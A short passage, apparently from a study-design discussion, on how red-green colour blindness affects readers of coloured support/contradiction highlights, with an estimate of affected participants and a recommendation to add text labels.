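The marks that Chu and colleagues tested rely on red and green, as do the highlights in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues. About 8 percent of men and 0.5 percent of women of northern European descent have trouble telling red from green. In a group of 131 such people, half of them men, five or six may see that a passage is marked but not be able to tell what the mark means.

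Readers who can't tell the highlight colours apart may be too few to change an average much, but their difficulty would be a serious problem in a finished product. If a contradiction looks the same as support, the display could reassure them when it should warn them. Labelling each passage "supports" or "contradicts" solves this for everyone. The experiment should include these labels from the start, because adding them later would create an untested display. Researchers can also ask participants about their colour vision at the end.
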